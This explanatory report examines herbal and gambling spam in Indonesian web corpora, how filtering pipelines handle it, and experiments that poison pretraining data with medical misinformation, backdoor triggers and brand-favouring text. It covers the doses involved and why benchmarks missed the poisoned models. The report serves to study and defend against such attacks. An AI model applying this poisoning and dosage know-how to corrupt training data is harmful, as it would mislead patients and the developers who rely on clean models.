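Some of the changes may be real. For version 3.0, the HPLT project removed near-duplicates across all the crawls at once in most languages, whereas for version 2.0 it removed them only within each crawl. Spam pages that use the same template are often near-duplicates, so the newer method may have removed more of them. That doesn't explain why Czech and German got worse. It also doesn't explain why Chinese got better, because the project did not apply the newer method to Chinese.

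A simpler explanation is that people disagree about what is unnatural. Of the two people who annotated the Czech documents in HPLT 3.0, one marked 34% as unnatural and the other marked 1%. The published range of 24–30% accounts for random variation in which documents were sampled but not for this disagreement, so it is far too narrow. Differences between languages may mostly be differences between annotators, and a figure for Indonesian from a single annotator would not have been very reliable either.

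The label is also too broad. The annotators of HPLT 2.0 reported lists of goods and services and ungrammatical advertisements, which sound like search spam, but also pages of menus and traces of Wikipedia's formatting code, which are harmless. They could also easily miss well-written spam, because for any document longer than 1,000 characters they saw only the first 500 characters and another 500 from the start of the second half. If a long article about blood sugar advertised a capsule only in its last paragraph, the annotators would probably not have seen it.

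Across all languages combined, a document from the newer Common Crawl crawls (2017 to 2020) was about half as likely to be unnatural as one from the older crawls or the Internet Archive. Burchell and colleagues think this is probably because Common Crawl changed how it chooses sites in 2017. It now favours sites that the rest of the web can reach through few links, a measure called harmonic centrality. This is supposed to avoid spam better. It should work against a new domain full of herbal advertisements, but less well against sellers who buy links. It may not help at all when sellers plant pages on a university's website, because the university is already well connected.

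### Gambling phrases and selling text

A computer can count phrases in a whole corpus, which avoids the problem of small samples. Oepen and colleagues listed the most common phrases in each language of HPLT 3.0 and picked out those that suggest poor or slanted text. In Indonesian, these include "slot online", which occurs 33 million times, and "judi online", which means online gambling. In Tumbuka and Ewe, two African languages, they are names for God and Jehovah.

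This is strong evidence that commercial spam can get into a cleaned Indonesian corpus in bulk. The gambling text survived even though the project had removed near-duplicates and discarded documents with low quality scores. Betting phrases were also more prominent than in HPLT 2.0, although the newer version removed duplicates more strictly. Gambling promoters may vary their pages enough to escape the duplicate filter, or the later crawls, which run to 2025, may contain more gambling text.

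A gambling page may repeat its key phrase many times, so the number of occurrences does not show how many pages are spam. If each page used the phrase 20 times, 33 million occurrences would come from about 1.7 million pages. HPLT 2.0 had 98 million Indonesian documents and version 3.0 is larger overall, so those pages would make up under 2% of the Indonesian corpus. At two uses per page, the share would be ten times as large. Some occurrences of "judi online" must also come from news reports about police raids and government bans.

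Herbal spam would be harder to find than gambling spam by counting phrases. Gambling promoters compete for the same few words, while herbal sellers divide their pages among many diseases, plants and brand names. A million pages that each promote a different capsule might not put any single phrase near the top of a list. Searching for combinations would work better, such as a disease name near an Indonesian phrase for "without side effects".

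HPLT's labels for types of text could also help. A program sorts documents into categories such as news reports, encyclopedia articles and descriptions with intent to sell. In several larger European languages, the category that includes selling text is the most common, at 37% of documents in Czech, 36% in Polish and 31% in German. That category includes pages from ordinary shops, so it doesn't measure spam. In Bangla and Somali, by contrast, 77% of documents are narrative, as are 84% in Nepali. In many languages, the narrative category consists largely of news.

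The Bangla figure suggests that a language can have many speakers without attracting many sellers. It fits the inspection of HPLT 2.0, where the Bangla reader marked 0% of the documents as unnatural. Bangla has only 11 million documents in that corpus, about a ninth of the Indonesian total, although the two languages have similar numbers of speakers. The amount of commercial text may depend more on how many people shop online in a language than on how many speak it. If so, Indonesian probably has much more commercial text than Bangla.

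The labels in HPLT 3.0 cover 104 languages, which should include Indonesian. A researcher could search the Indonesian pages with a selling label for names of diseases and read a few hundred of the matches. This would miss some herbal pages because they look like news or health articles. The labels are also sometimes wrong. Burchell and colleagues report that an earlier version of the labelling program had an average F1 score of 77% on the languages it was trained on and 66% on 11 others.

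### Why the audits miss false medical claims

A corpus could do very well in all four audits even if every health page in it made false claims to sell capsules. An invented example, written in good Indonesian, might say, "This leaf capsule brings your blood sugar back to normal in two weeks, so you can stop taking your tablets." Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers would have labelled this a natural sentence, the MADLAD-400 auditors would have kept it as plausible Indonesian, and an HPLT annotator would have found it natural too, unless the rest of the page was a list of keywords.

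The MADLAD-400 auditors were tolerant of commercial text. They approved one corpus with the note "ok scam tv products". This was reasonable because they were checking whether the text was usable for translation and language modelling, and a model can still learn grammar from an advertisement for a useless gadget.

Checking for false claims would also need different people. Kreutzer and colleagues had people who didn't know a language relabel some of its lines from CCAligned. These relabelers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct. Such audits are quick and easy to staff because anyone can see that a supposedly Javanese line is a string of product codes. A native speaker could get through 100 well-formed English lines in under two minutes. Checking a claim about metformin takes longer, and checking one in Indonesian takes someone who knows both the language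 and the medicine.

That audit did touch on facts in the translation datasets, where volunteers found pairs such as an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK and a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences were true at the time, but they aren't translations of each other. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that a translation program trained on such pairs could produce fluent sentences with the wrong facts. Those errors would come from the mismatched pairs, not from false claims on the original pages.

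Auditors can find a particular topic when they look for it. Kudugunta and colleagues noticed an unusual amount of pornography in the Mandarin part of their data, so they collected strings that typically occur on such pages and removed every document that contained one. This cut the number of documents by 17% and the size of the files by 56%, so one kind of commercial page had made up over half of the Mandarin text by volume. Auditors who checked only whether the text was in Mandarin would have accepted most of it.

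The same method would be harder to use on herbal spam. Pornographic pages contain words that other pages rarely use, but a hospital's warning about a capsule and the drug regulator's recall notices contain the same brand name as the advertisement. A list of brand names would find pages on the right topic, but someone would then have to read them to separate the advertisements from the warnings and recalls.

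### What a small sample can miss

Even with a perfect label for herbal spam, the samples in these audits would be small. If a share *p* of a corpus is spam, the chance that *n* random documents include none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that a clean sample still leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The results for the 38 million cleaned Indonesian documents in MADLAD-400 are:

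| Documents read, none of them spam | Spam share could still be about | Spam documents in 38 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 5.3 million |
| 100 | 3% | 1.1 million |
| 200 | 1.5% | 570,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 114,000 |

An auditor who reads 20 Indonesian documents and finds no spam can rule out a corpus that is one-fifth spam, but not one with several million spam pages. Even if the auditor reads 100 documents and finds none, the corpus could still contain over a million spam pages. Kreutzer and colleagues sampled lines rather than documents, but the same arithmetic applies to the share of lines that are spam.

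For medical advice, the share of health text that is spam matters more than the share of the whole corpus, because a model's answer about diabetes presumably depends mostly on text about diabetes. Health pages are a small part of the web, so a random sample of the corpus can easily miss the problem. Suppose that 1% of Indonesian documents are about health and a third of those promote a dubious remedy. Only one document in 300 is then remedy spam, and an auditor who reads 100 random documents has a 72% chance of seeing none, even though the corpus contains some 127,000 such pages.

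Auditors can solve this by sampling only health pages. Under the same assumptions, about 33 of 100 random health pages would promote a dubious remedy, and the auditors could estimate the true share at roughly 24% to 43%. At least two pharmacists should label every page independently, using written rules for what counts as promotion. Otherwise the result could depend on who labels the pages as much as the Czech result did.

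## What filters remove from web text and what passes

The automatic checks that developers run on crawled pages are fairly good at catching crude search spam, such as lists of keywords. A well-written article that recommends a sham cure is much more likely to pass.

Two invented Indonesian pages show the difference. The first repeats *obat diabetes Surabaya, obat diabetes Bandung, obat diabetes Malang, obat diabetes Medan* ("diabetes medicine" and a city) for 300 words. The second is an 800-word article about blood sugar. It correctly explains what insulin does, then adds: *Kapsul daun ini menurunkan gula darah dalam dua minggu, sehingga Anda tidak perlu lagi minum obat* ("This leaf capsule lowers blood sugar in two weeks, so you no longer need to take medicine").

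| Step | Keyword page | Fluent article |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Passes, unless the site is on the list | Passes, unless the site is on the list |
| Language identification | Probably passes | Passes |
| Minimum length | Passes | Passes |
| Repetition and function words | Very likely fails | Passes |
| Removal of duplicates | Depends on how the copies differ | One copy passes |
| Learned quality score | Fails | Depends on what the score rewards |

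Pipelines differ in which of these steps they include and in what order.

### Addresses and languages

The blocklist that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2 covers adult sites, so it doesn't filter out herbal shops. A developer could add known sellers of illegal remedies, but sellers can buy new domains cheaply, so the list would soon be out of date. Blocking would also work badly against sellers who plant pages on a university's website, because it would remove the university's own pages too.

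People can also check sites by hand. For Sketch Engine's *idTenTen*, an Indonesian web corpus of 7.1 billion words for linguists, the makers read sample texts from the largest sites and removed spam and poor writing. This could well catch a large site selling herbal remedies, and a human reader can notice a false claim. But the corpus has over 28 million documents, so spam on thousands of small sites would mostly remain in it.

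The classifier that identifies each page's language also gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Penedo and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each language:

cutoff = median confidence − one standard deviation

The cutoff for each language is the median classifier score of its pages minus one standard deviation, kept between 0.3 and 0.9. If Indonesian pages had a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the cutoff would be 0.80. The classifier uses short sequences of letters rather than grammar, so it can still identify a list of Indonesian keywords as Indonesian.

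### Repetition and function words

The clearest attempt to catch search spam comes from ROOTS, the corpus used to train the multilingual language model BLOOM. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, 2023) took 62% of the text from sources volunteers had chosen and the other 38% from a web crawl. They wanted the crawled part to contain only pages written by people for people.

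One of their best signs of machine-made text was a shortage of function words, which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not". Keyword pages tend to lack function words because the pages are mostly nouns and place names. None of the 12 words in the four phrases from the keyword page is a function word. In the sentence about the leaf capsule, at least 5 of the 16 words are function words (*ini*, *dalam*, *sehingga*, *Anda* and *tidak*).

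Laurençon and colleagues also measured how often a page repeats sequences of words:

repetition = occurrences of sequences that appear at least twice ÷ occurrences of all sequences

The four keyword phrases contain 11 two-word sequences, and *obat diabetes* accounts for 4 of them, so the score is 36%. The capsule sentence has 15 two-word sequences, all different, so it scores zero. The full article would score higher than that sentence because it keeps mentioning *gula darah* (blood sugar), but it should still look like ordinary prose.

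Native speakers set the filter cutoffs for 13 languages, including Indonesian. Together the filters removed 10.4% of the Indonesian documents, compared with 17.2% of the English and 48.8% of the Bangla. Different people chose the cutoffs for each language, so the lower figure for Indonesian doesn't mean that its crawl had less spam.

Another rule removed pages with too many words from a list of pornographic terms. Laurençon and colleagues told the people who compiled the lists to leave out any word with a medical use. That protects honest pages about sexual health, but it lets through an advertisement that uses clinical language to sell a male stamina capsule.

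The function-word rule in FineWeb2 (Penedo et al.) is weaker because it requires only two common words in the whole document. A spammer could satisfy it by writing *obat untuk diabetes yang ampuh* ("an effective medicine for diabetes") once. The repetition rules would probably still catch a page of keywords, but spammers can now have a chatbot write whole articles with normal grammar, and neither kind of rule is much use against those.

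### Duplicates

To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues split each page into overlapping five-word sequences and reduced these to 14 groups of eight numbers. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If *s* is the share of sequences that the pages have in common, out of all the sequences in either page, then

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The chance is almost 100% when *s* is 0.9, 77% when it is 0.75 and only 5% when it is 0.5.

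Suppose an affiliate copies the 800-word article and changes the brand name in five places. Each change affects at most five sequences, so *s* is about 0.94 and the filter will almost certainly detect the duplicate. If the affiliate asks a chatbot to rewrite the article instead, the two versions will share few five-word sequences and both will stay.

The filter can also miss crude templates. If one page repeats *obat diabetes Surabaya* and another repeats *obat diabetes Bandung*, every five-word sequence contains a city name, so the pages share no sequences. The repetition rules have to catch these pages.

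Removing duplicates does not always reduce a page's influence. Penedo and colleagues recorded how many copies each page had, then repeated some pages in the training data up to ten times. They most often repeated pages with copy counts at which their quality filters had rejected the smallest share of pages. In French, the filters rejected more of the pages with no copies and more of those with a great many, so the pages repeated most had a moderate number of copies. This generally improved the models, but if a few dozen affiliates had copied the article about the leaf capsule, it might fall within that moderate range and appear several times in the training data.

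### Scores based on good and bad text

Some pipelines use a small language model to measure a page's perplexity, which is lower when the text is easier for the model to predict. Pages that resemble the model's training text have low perplexity. Laurençon and colleagues trained such models on the openings of Wikipedia articles and discarded the pages with the highest perplexity. They kept the cutoffs lenient so that the corpus would not contain only text like Wikipedia's. The keyword page would have high perplexity, and the article's explanation of insulin would have low perplexity.

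A model that has seen only good text may not recognise polite advertising. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KenLM*, therefore trained two small models. The "good" one learned from scientific papers and textbook-style text, and the "bad" one from tweets and spam messages. They combined the two perplexities, after putting them on a common scale:

score = 0.7 × good perplexity − 0.3 × bad perplexity

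On this scale, 0 is average and each unit is one standard deviation. The filter keeps pages with low scores. In an invented example, a hospital's page and the article about the leaf capsule both have a good perplexity of −0.5. The hospital's page doesn't resemble spam and has a bad perplexity of 0.5, so its score is −0.50. The article resembles spam and has a bad perplexity of −1.5, so its score is 0.10. Using both models separates the two pages, which the good model alone could not do.

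Kim and colleagues tested the method on 211 million English documents. When they kept the best-scoring 30%, the pair of models retained 82% of the documents that another classifier had rated as educational. The good model alone retained 71%, and a model trained on Wikipedia retained 55%. These figures measure how much educational text the method keeps, not how much advertising it removes. As an example of advertising, they give text from an online casino that passed the good model but failed the combined test. They did not train a language model on the filtered text.

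Adding hate speech to the tweets and spam used as examples of bad text made the results worse, probably because hate speech is too unlike ordinary web pages. An Indonesian version of the filter should therefore learn from Indonesian advertisements for herbal products, including well-written ones. Even then, it would recognise the style of a sales pitch rather than the false claim, so a page promoting a sham cure in the style of a medical journal could still pass.

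### Educational scores

Newer pipelines often use a large language model to judge quality. Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, did this for a Hindi corpus of about 90 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They had the model Qwen2.5-32B rate 320,000 documents from 1 to 5 for educational value, trained a much smaller classifier on these ratings, and used it to score the whole corpus.

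The rating instructions reserve scores of 3 or higher for informative text that would suit a school. Text that mixes educational and other material gets a 2, and nonsense or very short text gets a 1. The instructions include no criterion for accuracy. A separate toxicity rating covers insults, hate speech and threats, so a polite recommendation of a sham cure would probably be rated harmless.

The keyword page would get a 1. The article is harder to predict because its explanation of insulin reads like school biology, but its sales pitch lowers its score towards 2. If the developer keeps only pages that score at least 3, the article may or may not pass. A hospital's explanation of diabetes has no sales pitch and should score higher on average, so educational scoring may favour sound health pages without checking any facts. It could also discard useful pages, such as a short leaflet on when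 to take metformin, which teaches nothing on a school curriculum.

For medical advice, a filter helps only if it removes sham pages at a higher rate than sound ones. Suppose again that a third of Indonesian health pages promote a dubious remedy, and that the filter keeps 30% of those and 60% of the sound pages. The sham share of what remains falls from 33% to 20%. If the filter keeps the same percentage of both, such as 60%, the share stays at 33%, however much text the developer discards.

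Researchers could measure these rates for FineWeb2's ordinary rules, because Penedo and colleagues published both the data from before quality filtering and the final corpus. Pharmacists would need to label a sample of Indonesian health pages from the earlier version, and the researchers could then check which pages remained in the final corpus. To catch most of the sham pages, though, a developer would probably have to check their medical claims, for example against a knowledge graph (a database of established links between drugs, diseases and effects).

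### A Thai pipeline, step by step

The most detailed figures for a Southeast Asian language come from Thai. Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Mangosteen*, adapted an English pipeline and counted the documents left after each step. They also trained a small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens from each version of the crawl. They tested the models on two sets of language tasks, SEA-HELM and the Thai LLM Benchmark:

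| Version of the crawl | Documents left | Removed at this step | SEA-HELM | Thai LLM Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 202 million | – | 7.04 | 2.08 |
| Thai text only | 175 million | 13% | 9.21 | 2.07 |
| After quality filters | 35.6 million | 80% | 17.64 | 2.50 |
| After removing duplicates | 26.0 million | 27% | 12.29 | 2.52 |
| After content filters | 25.1 million | 3% | 17.80 | 2.53 |

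The language step kept documents in which at least half the characters were Thai. This rule can't work for Indonesian, which shares its alphabet with English and many other languages. The quality filters removed 139.4 million documents, far more than any other step. They discarded pages with too few words, too much repetition, leftover computer code or phrases such as "read more".

The content filters covered pornography, gambling and personal information. To train the gambling classifier, Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues labelled a document as gambling if it contained at least three different words from a list, or if a language model judged that it promoted gambling. People then checked a sample. The same method could work for herbal spam, but the word list would also pick up regulators' warnings, so the labelling would have to rely mainly on the language model's judgement of whether a document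 promotes a product.

The quality filters clearly helped, at least on SEA-HELM. The later results are harder to believe. The score fell by about 5 points when the researchers removed duplicates and rose by more than 5 when they removed another 3% of the documents. Chance could explain much of both changes, because there was only one small model for each version. SEA-HELM tests skills such as translating, summarising and following instructions, so it provides little evidence about medical advice.

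Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues then ran the Thai part of FineWeb2 through their pipeline. Penedo and colleagues had already cleaned this text, but it still contained material from gambling sites, which are illegal in Thailand. The Thai pipeline cut it from 35.9 million documents to 17.1 million. The content filters accounted for about 0.8 million of the documents removed. A model trained on the remaining text scored 15.68 on SEA-HELM, up from 11.34, but its score on the other benchmark fell from 2.55 to 2.49.

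This is good evidence that a general multilingual pipeline can leave in spam that local researchers know to look for. Penedo and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. FineWeb2 produced better models than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, but pipelines that experts designed for a single language sometimes produced even better ones.

In a larger test, Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues continued training SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model with 8 billion parameters, on 47.4 billion tokens of cleaned web text and other Thai sources. After the same instruction training, the new model averaged 43.4 on SEA-HELM, compared with 39.3 for the original, but scored much lower on the safety part, at 6.6 compared with 17.2. They do not explain why, but cleaner training text evidently doesn't guarantee a safer model.

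### What strict filtering costs

The Thai experiment didn't test what happens when filtering leaves too little text. Each small model was trained on 10 billion tokens, and even the cleanest version of the crawl had 38.6 billion. A language with a tenth as much text would have run out before reaching 10 billion.

One of the Thai rules also seems to remove many documents for little gain. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues raised the minimum length from 50 words to 200 because many shorter pages came from gambling and pornography sites or were otherwise poor. About 40% of the documents in their sample of 200,000 had fewer than 200 words. In support of the change, they reported that a minimum of 171 words lowered the median perplexity from 707 to 693, an improvement of only 2%. The 200-word rule would remove a short warning from a drug regulator but keep the 800-word article about the leaf capsule.

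Harsh filtering can still help a smaller language if it removes the right pages. Penedo and colleagues got their best results for Swahili with a language cutoff that discarded almost 65% of the pages, many of which were probably not in Swahili. In roughly a third of the about 1,900 languages in their data, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the language's characteristic words. The team removed these documents unless the web address suggested the right language, an exception they made because their word lists were sometimes too short.

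The loss of text is clearer for filters based on educational scores. In the Hindi corpus, documents that score at least 3 contain about 49 billion of the 90 billion tokens, and those that score at least 4 contain under 15 billion. Hindi text was already so scarce that Fatimah and colleagues trained their first model on the whole corpus five times. With a cutoff of 3, they would have had to repeat the remaining text seven or eight times to train for as long. That repetition would also expose the model more often to any sham cure that passed the filter. They used a cutoff of 3 for a second model, but they also made about half of its training text English, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the cutoff.

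## Experiments that put false medical text into training data

Some well-written sham pages pass the filters, and researchers have tested how such text affects a model by deliberately adding false passages to training data. The experiments show fairly clearly that a tiny share of false text can change a model during pretraining. The evidence that the change lasts in a finished chatbot is much weaker, and none of the experiments below used Indonesian.

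### Vaccine misinformation in an English corpus

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known medical experiment, described in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*. They started from the Pile, a large and almost entirely English corpus that includes medical papers. They replaced some of its text with medical misinformation written by a language model, then trained some models on the altered corpus and others on the original. Reviewers with clinical training, who did not know which model had produced each passage, judged whether it could harm a patient.

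At the smallest dose, vaccine misinformation made up one million of the 100 billion training tokens (0.001%), or 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. Tangermann quotes the result as "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content" in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

The reported 4.8% increase could be a large effect or a very small one. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this dose. If both figures describe the same models and the same kind of error, an increase of 4.8 percentage points would mean that the clean model was wrong a little over 2% of the time and that the misinformation roughly tripled its errors. A relative increase of 4.8% would mean that the clean model was already wrong nearly 7% of the time and that the misinformation added very few errors.

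TechSpot also reports that the altered models produced more harmful content on medical topics that the planted articles did not cover. Besides teaching the models particular false claims, the articles may have made them more likely to write carelessly about medicine in general. If spam has the same effect, pages advertising slimming capsules could affect a model's answers about diabetes.

According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, popular medical benchmarks did not detect the altered models. This is not very surprising, because a benchmark covers all of medicine. If 10 of 1,000 exam questions are about vaccines and a model gets 5 more of them wrong, its score falls by only half a percentage point.

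Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found something similar outside medicine. They further trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and another copy on the true versions. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the copy trained on false statements scored 4.4 points below the original model but only 0.3 points below the copy trained on true ones, and that 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison between the two copies shows that almost all of the loss came from the extra training rather than the false statements.

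### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph. Such a check picks out the medical terms in a passage and looks up whether the graph contains the stated link between them. It should find a link between metformin and type 2 diabetes, but none to support a claim that a leaf capsule can replace metformin, so it would flag that claim.

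NYU Langone reports that the check caught 91.9% of the malicious content from the altered models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives it an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about 20% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. The check works with any model and runs on ordinary hardware.

False alarms would probably be much more common in ordinary use. If half of the test passages were harmful, for example, the check must have flagged over a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 5% of a chatbot's medical answers were harmful, fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

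Herbal remedies would also be hard to check. If the graph has no entry for ginger and nausea, the program will flag harmless advice about using one for the other. The program could also miss a sentence such as "Many people with diabetes take this capsule and feel better", because it doesn't state a medical link that the graph could contradict. A version for Indonesia would need the Indonesian names of drugs, diseases and plants, and preferably evidence about common kinds of jamu.

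### Why 250 documents can be enough for a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must plant a certain share of the training text or a certain number of documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, most of them on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. The planted documents contained a trigger phrase and were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after that phrase but otherwise write normally.

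The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size and failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, about a sixth of the smallest dose of vaccine misinformation. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not protect them.

It does not follow that 250 herbal pages could change what a model says about diabetes. A trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so no clean text shows the model a different way to continue it. A false claim about metformin has to compete with true ones. As a rough illustration, suppose a model simply copies the proportions in its training text:

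chance of the false answer = false pages ÷ (false pages + true pages)

If a corpus has 250 false pages on a subject and no true ones, a randomly chosen page on that subject has a 100% chance of being false, however large the rest of the corpus is. Adding 25,000 true pages lowers the chance to about 1%. The number of planted documents can therefore stay constant for a trigger that appears nowhere else, while the number of false pages about metformin probably has to grow with the amount of true text about it.

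If a capsule's brand name appears only on the seller's own pages, the model has almost no other text about it to learn from, and a few hundred pages might be enough to teach it that the capsule treats diabetes. Souly and colleagues did not test this, or whether the planted behaviour survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

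### Text that favours one brand

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes an experiment that is closer to what a capsule seller does. The researchers wrote short passages that favour Pfizer over Moderna, Boeing over Airbus, or Citroën over Renault. One passage recommends Pfizer's vaccine to people who want fewer side effects. They mixed the passages into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Then they checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence that favoured the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

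The results for the largest model, before and after it learned to follow instructions, were:

| Share of biased text in pretraining | Preferred the promoted company after pretraining | Preferred it after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

This experiment is good evidence that 0.001% of biased text can skew a model during pretraining. The bias mostly disappeared after instruction tuning, even though the tuning text wasn't chosen to correct it. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift from the highest dose, and the largest kept under 15%. Today's chatbots are far larger and get much more post-training, so they may keep even less. The largest model's remaining shifts of two or three points could be due to chance, because the researchers tested only 20 comparisons for each pair of companies.

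The results also suggest that the amount of biased text matters more than its share of the training data. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share means more biased text for a larger model. A 65-million-parameter model trained with about 260,000 biased tokens (0.01%) shifted by 9.5 points, and a 709-million-parameter model trained with about 284,000 (0.001%) shifted by 11.1 points. The pattern is not exact, because a 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points with about 600,000 biased tokens, while the largest model shifted by 11.2 points with about 520,000.

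### Real false posts about bushfires

A test that compares two prepared sentences can miss other effects of false text. Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation and studied the text models write when less constrained. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

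The researchers further trained separate copies of a model on 100 passages from the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answers responded to prompts that did not mention arson.

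Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others repeated the story with a different number, such as 13. When Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately, the model learned the false story from passages containing the phrase "arrests for arson", even when they gave the correct figure of 24. A model trained on herbal spam might likewise omit the brand name and the promise of results in two weeks but still suggest that herbs can replace tablets, and a researcher who searched its answers for brand names would miss that suggestion.

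The false posts made up 1.76% of the extra training text, over 1,700 times the smallest dose of vaccine misinformation, and came at the end of the model's training. The experiment therefore helps show what a model retains from false text, but not how little false text is enough to affect it.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model's answer to a direct question is a poor guide to how it uses a false fact. They trained eight models on false capitals, using 1,000 statements for each country. The models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons. In a guessing game, a fixed program chose a capital based on each model's yes-or-no answers. It picked the false one only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. Conversely, some facts that the models got right in direct comparisons still led to false choices in the game. A chatbot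 might therefore say that a capsule can't replace metformin, but leave metformin out when a patient asks for a weekly treatment plan.

### When true and false text compete

Real web text contains both sound and false claims about diabetes, and the model has to learn from the mixture. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied such conflicts with mathematics problems. Small models saw each problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

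share = probability of the correct answer ÷ (probability of the correct answer + total probability of the possible wrong answers)

so a model that merely copied the proportions in its training text would score 50%.

A model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, a modest preference for the truth, when the errors were random, but 49% when the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule. In a further test with models of up to 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov made each wrong answer predictable from its problem, and the share of the correct answer fell from 55% to 43%.

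Herbal spam is more like the consistent errors, because sellers of different capsules make much the same claims, that the product is natural, has no side effects and makes tablets unnecessary. A model may therefore have no built-in tendency to discount these claims, and its answers could depend heavily on the balance of honest and dishonest pages about the exact question. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because medical pages also contain clues about their reliability, such as a hospital's name or references to trials, and a large model could learn to use them.

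True text probably has to address a false claim directly to counteract it. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training some of the altered models on text that left out the affected countries, false capitals rose from 121 to 146 of 165 answers. Training on the correct capitals suppressed the false ones. By analogy, more Indonesian text about cooking or football would do little to offset a false claim about metformin, while accurate pages about diabetes treatment could help.

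Correction may also leave damage that a simple question does not reveal. In one experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training data, and later training on the truth restored the correct answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the guessing game, however, those models were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while clean models with the same extra training were right 88.4% of the time. The corrected models rarely chose the old false capital, so they seem to have lost some ability to use the facts rather than retained the false ones. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually do on the web, the models were right 82.7% of the time after correction.

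### Whether false claims cross languages

If false claims spread easily between languages, English corrections could protect Indonesian users, but Indonesian spam could also affect answers in English. The experiment by Gaber and colleagues used invented facts, which transferred poorly between languages. A model cannot distinguish an invented fact from a false claim that nothing else in its training data contradicts, so such a claim would probably transfer just as poorly.

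*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* tested true facts, which should show how well English text can correct a claim in another language. Each question had five possible answers. After the researchers removed the facts' subjects from the Persian training text, the model answered correctly in Persian for 40% of the facts it knew in English, compared with 27.5% for a model with no Persian training.

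Facts about subjects that are common in English transferred better. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text hardly transferred. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, the model got about half the facts right in Persian. Facts about Persian subjects transferred especially poorly, at 25%, because English text rarely mentions those subjects.

A model might therefore learn what metformin does from English text and be able to use some of that knowledge in Indonesian. English text is much less likely to help with a local plant, and it may not mention a particular capsule at all. Indonesian spam is unlikely to have much effect on English answers about metformin, because there is much more English text about it. These are inferences from true and invented facts. A direct test would plant a false remedy claim in the Indonesian text, vary how much English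 text contradicts it, and ask about the remedy in both languages.

### How many Indonesian pages would match the dose

The cleaned Indonesian text in MADLAD-400 has 148.3 billion characters, or about 3,900 per document. The whole corpus has 18.3 trillion. The smallest vaccine dose could correspond to quite different numbers of Indonesian pages:

| What stays the same as in the vaccine experiment | False text needed | Average Indonesian pages | Share of Indonesian documents |
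|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the Indonesian text (0.001%) | 1.48 million characters | 380 | 0.001% |
| Amount of false text (1 million tokens) | about 4 million characters | about 1,000 | 0.003% |
| Share of the whole corpus (0.001%) | 183 million characters | 47,000 | 0.12% |

The experiment supports the figure of 47,000, because Alber and colleagues calculated their dose as a share of all the training text. It does not show that 380 spam pages can corrupt a model's Indonesian answers. They used the same method to estimate the dose for Llama 2, a larger model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Their estimate, quoted by TechSpot, was 40,000 articles, which is 20 times as many as in their experiment for 20 times as much text.

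The number could still be lower than 47,000. The Pile is almost entirely English, so the experiment could not separate the effect of false text's share of one language from the effect of its share of the whole corpus. If little knowledge crosses between languages, English text does little to dilute Indonesian spam, and the spam's share of the Indonesian text may matter more. The results on triggers and brand preferences also suggest that the absolute amount can matter more than the share. Developers also often repeat text in smaller languages during training. If a developer used the Indonesian text three times, about 16,000 different pages would provide the same dose as 47,000 pages used once.

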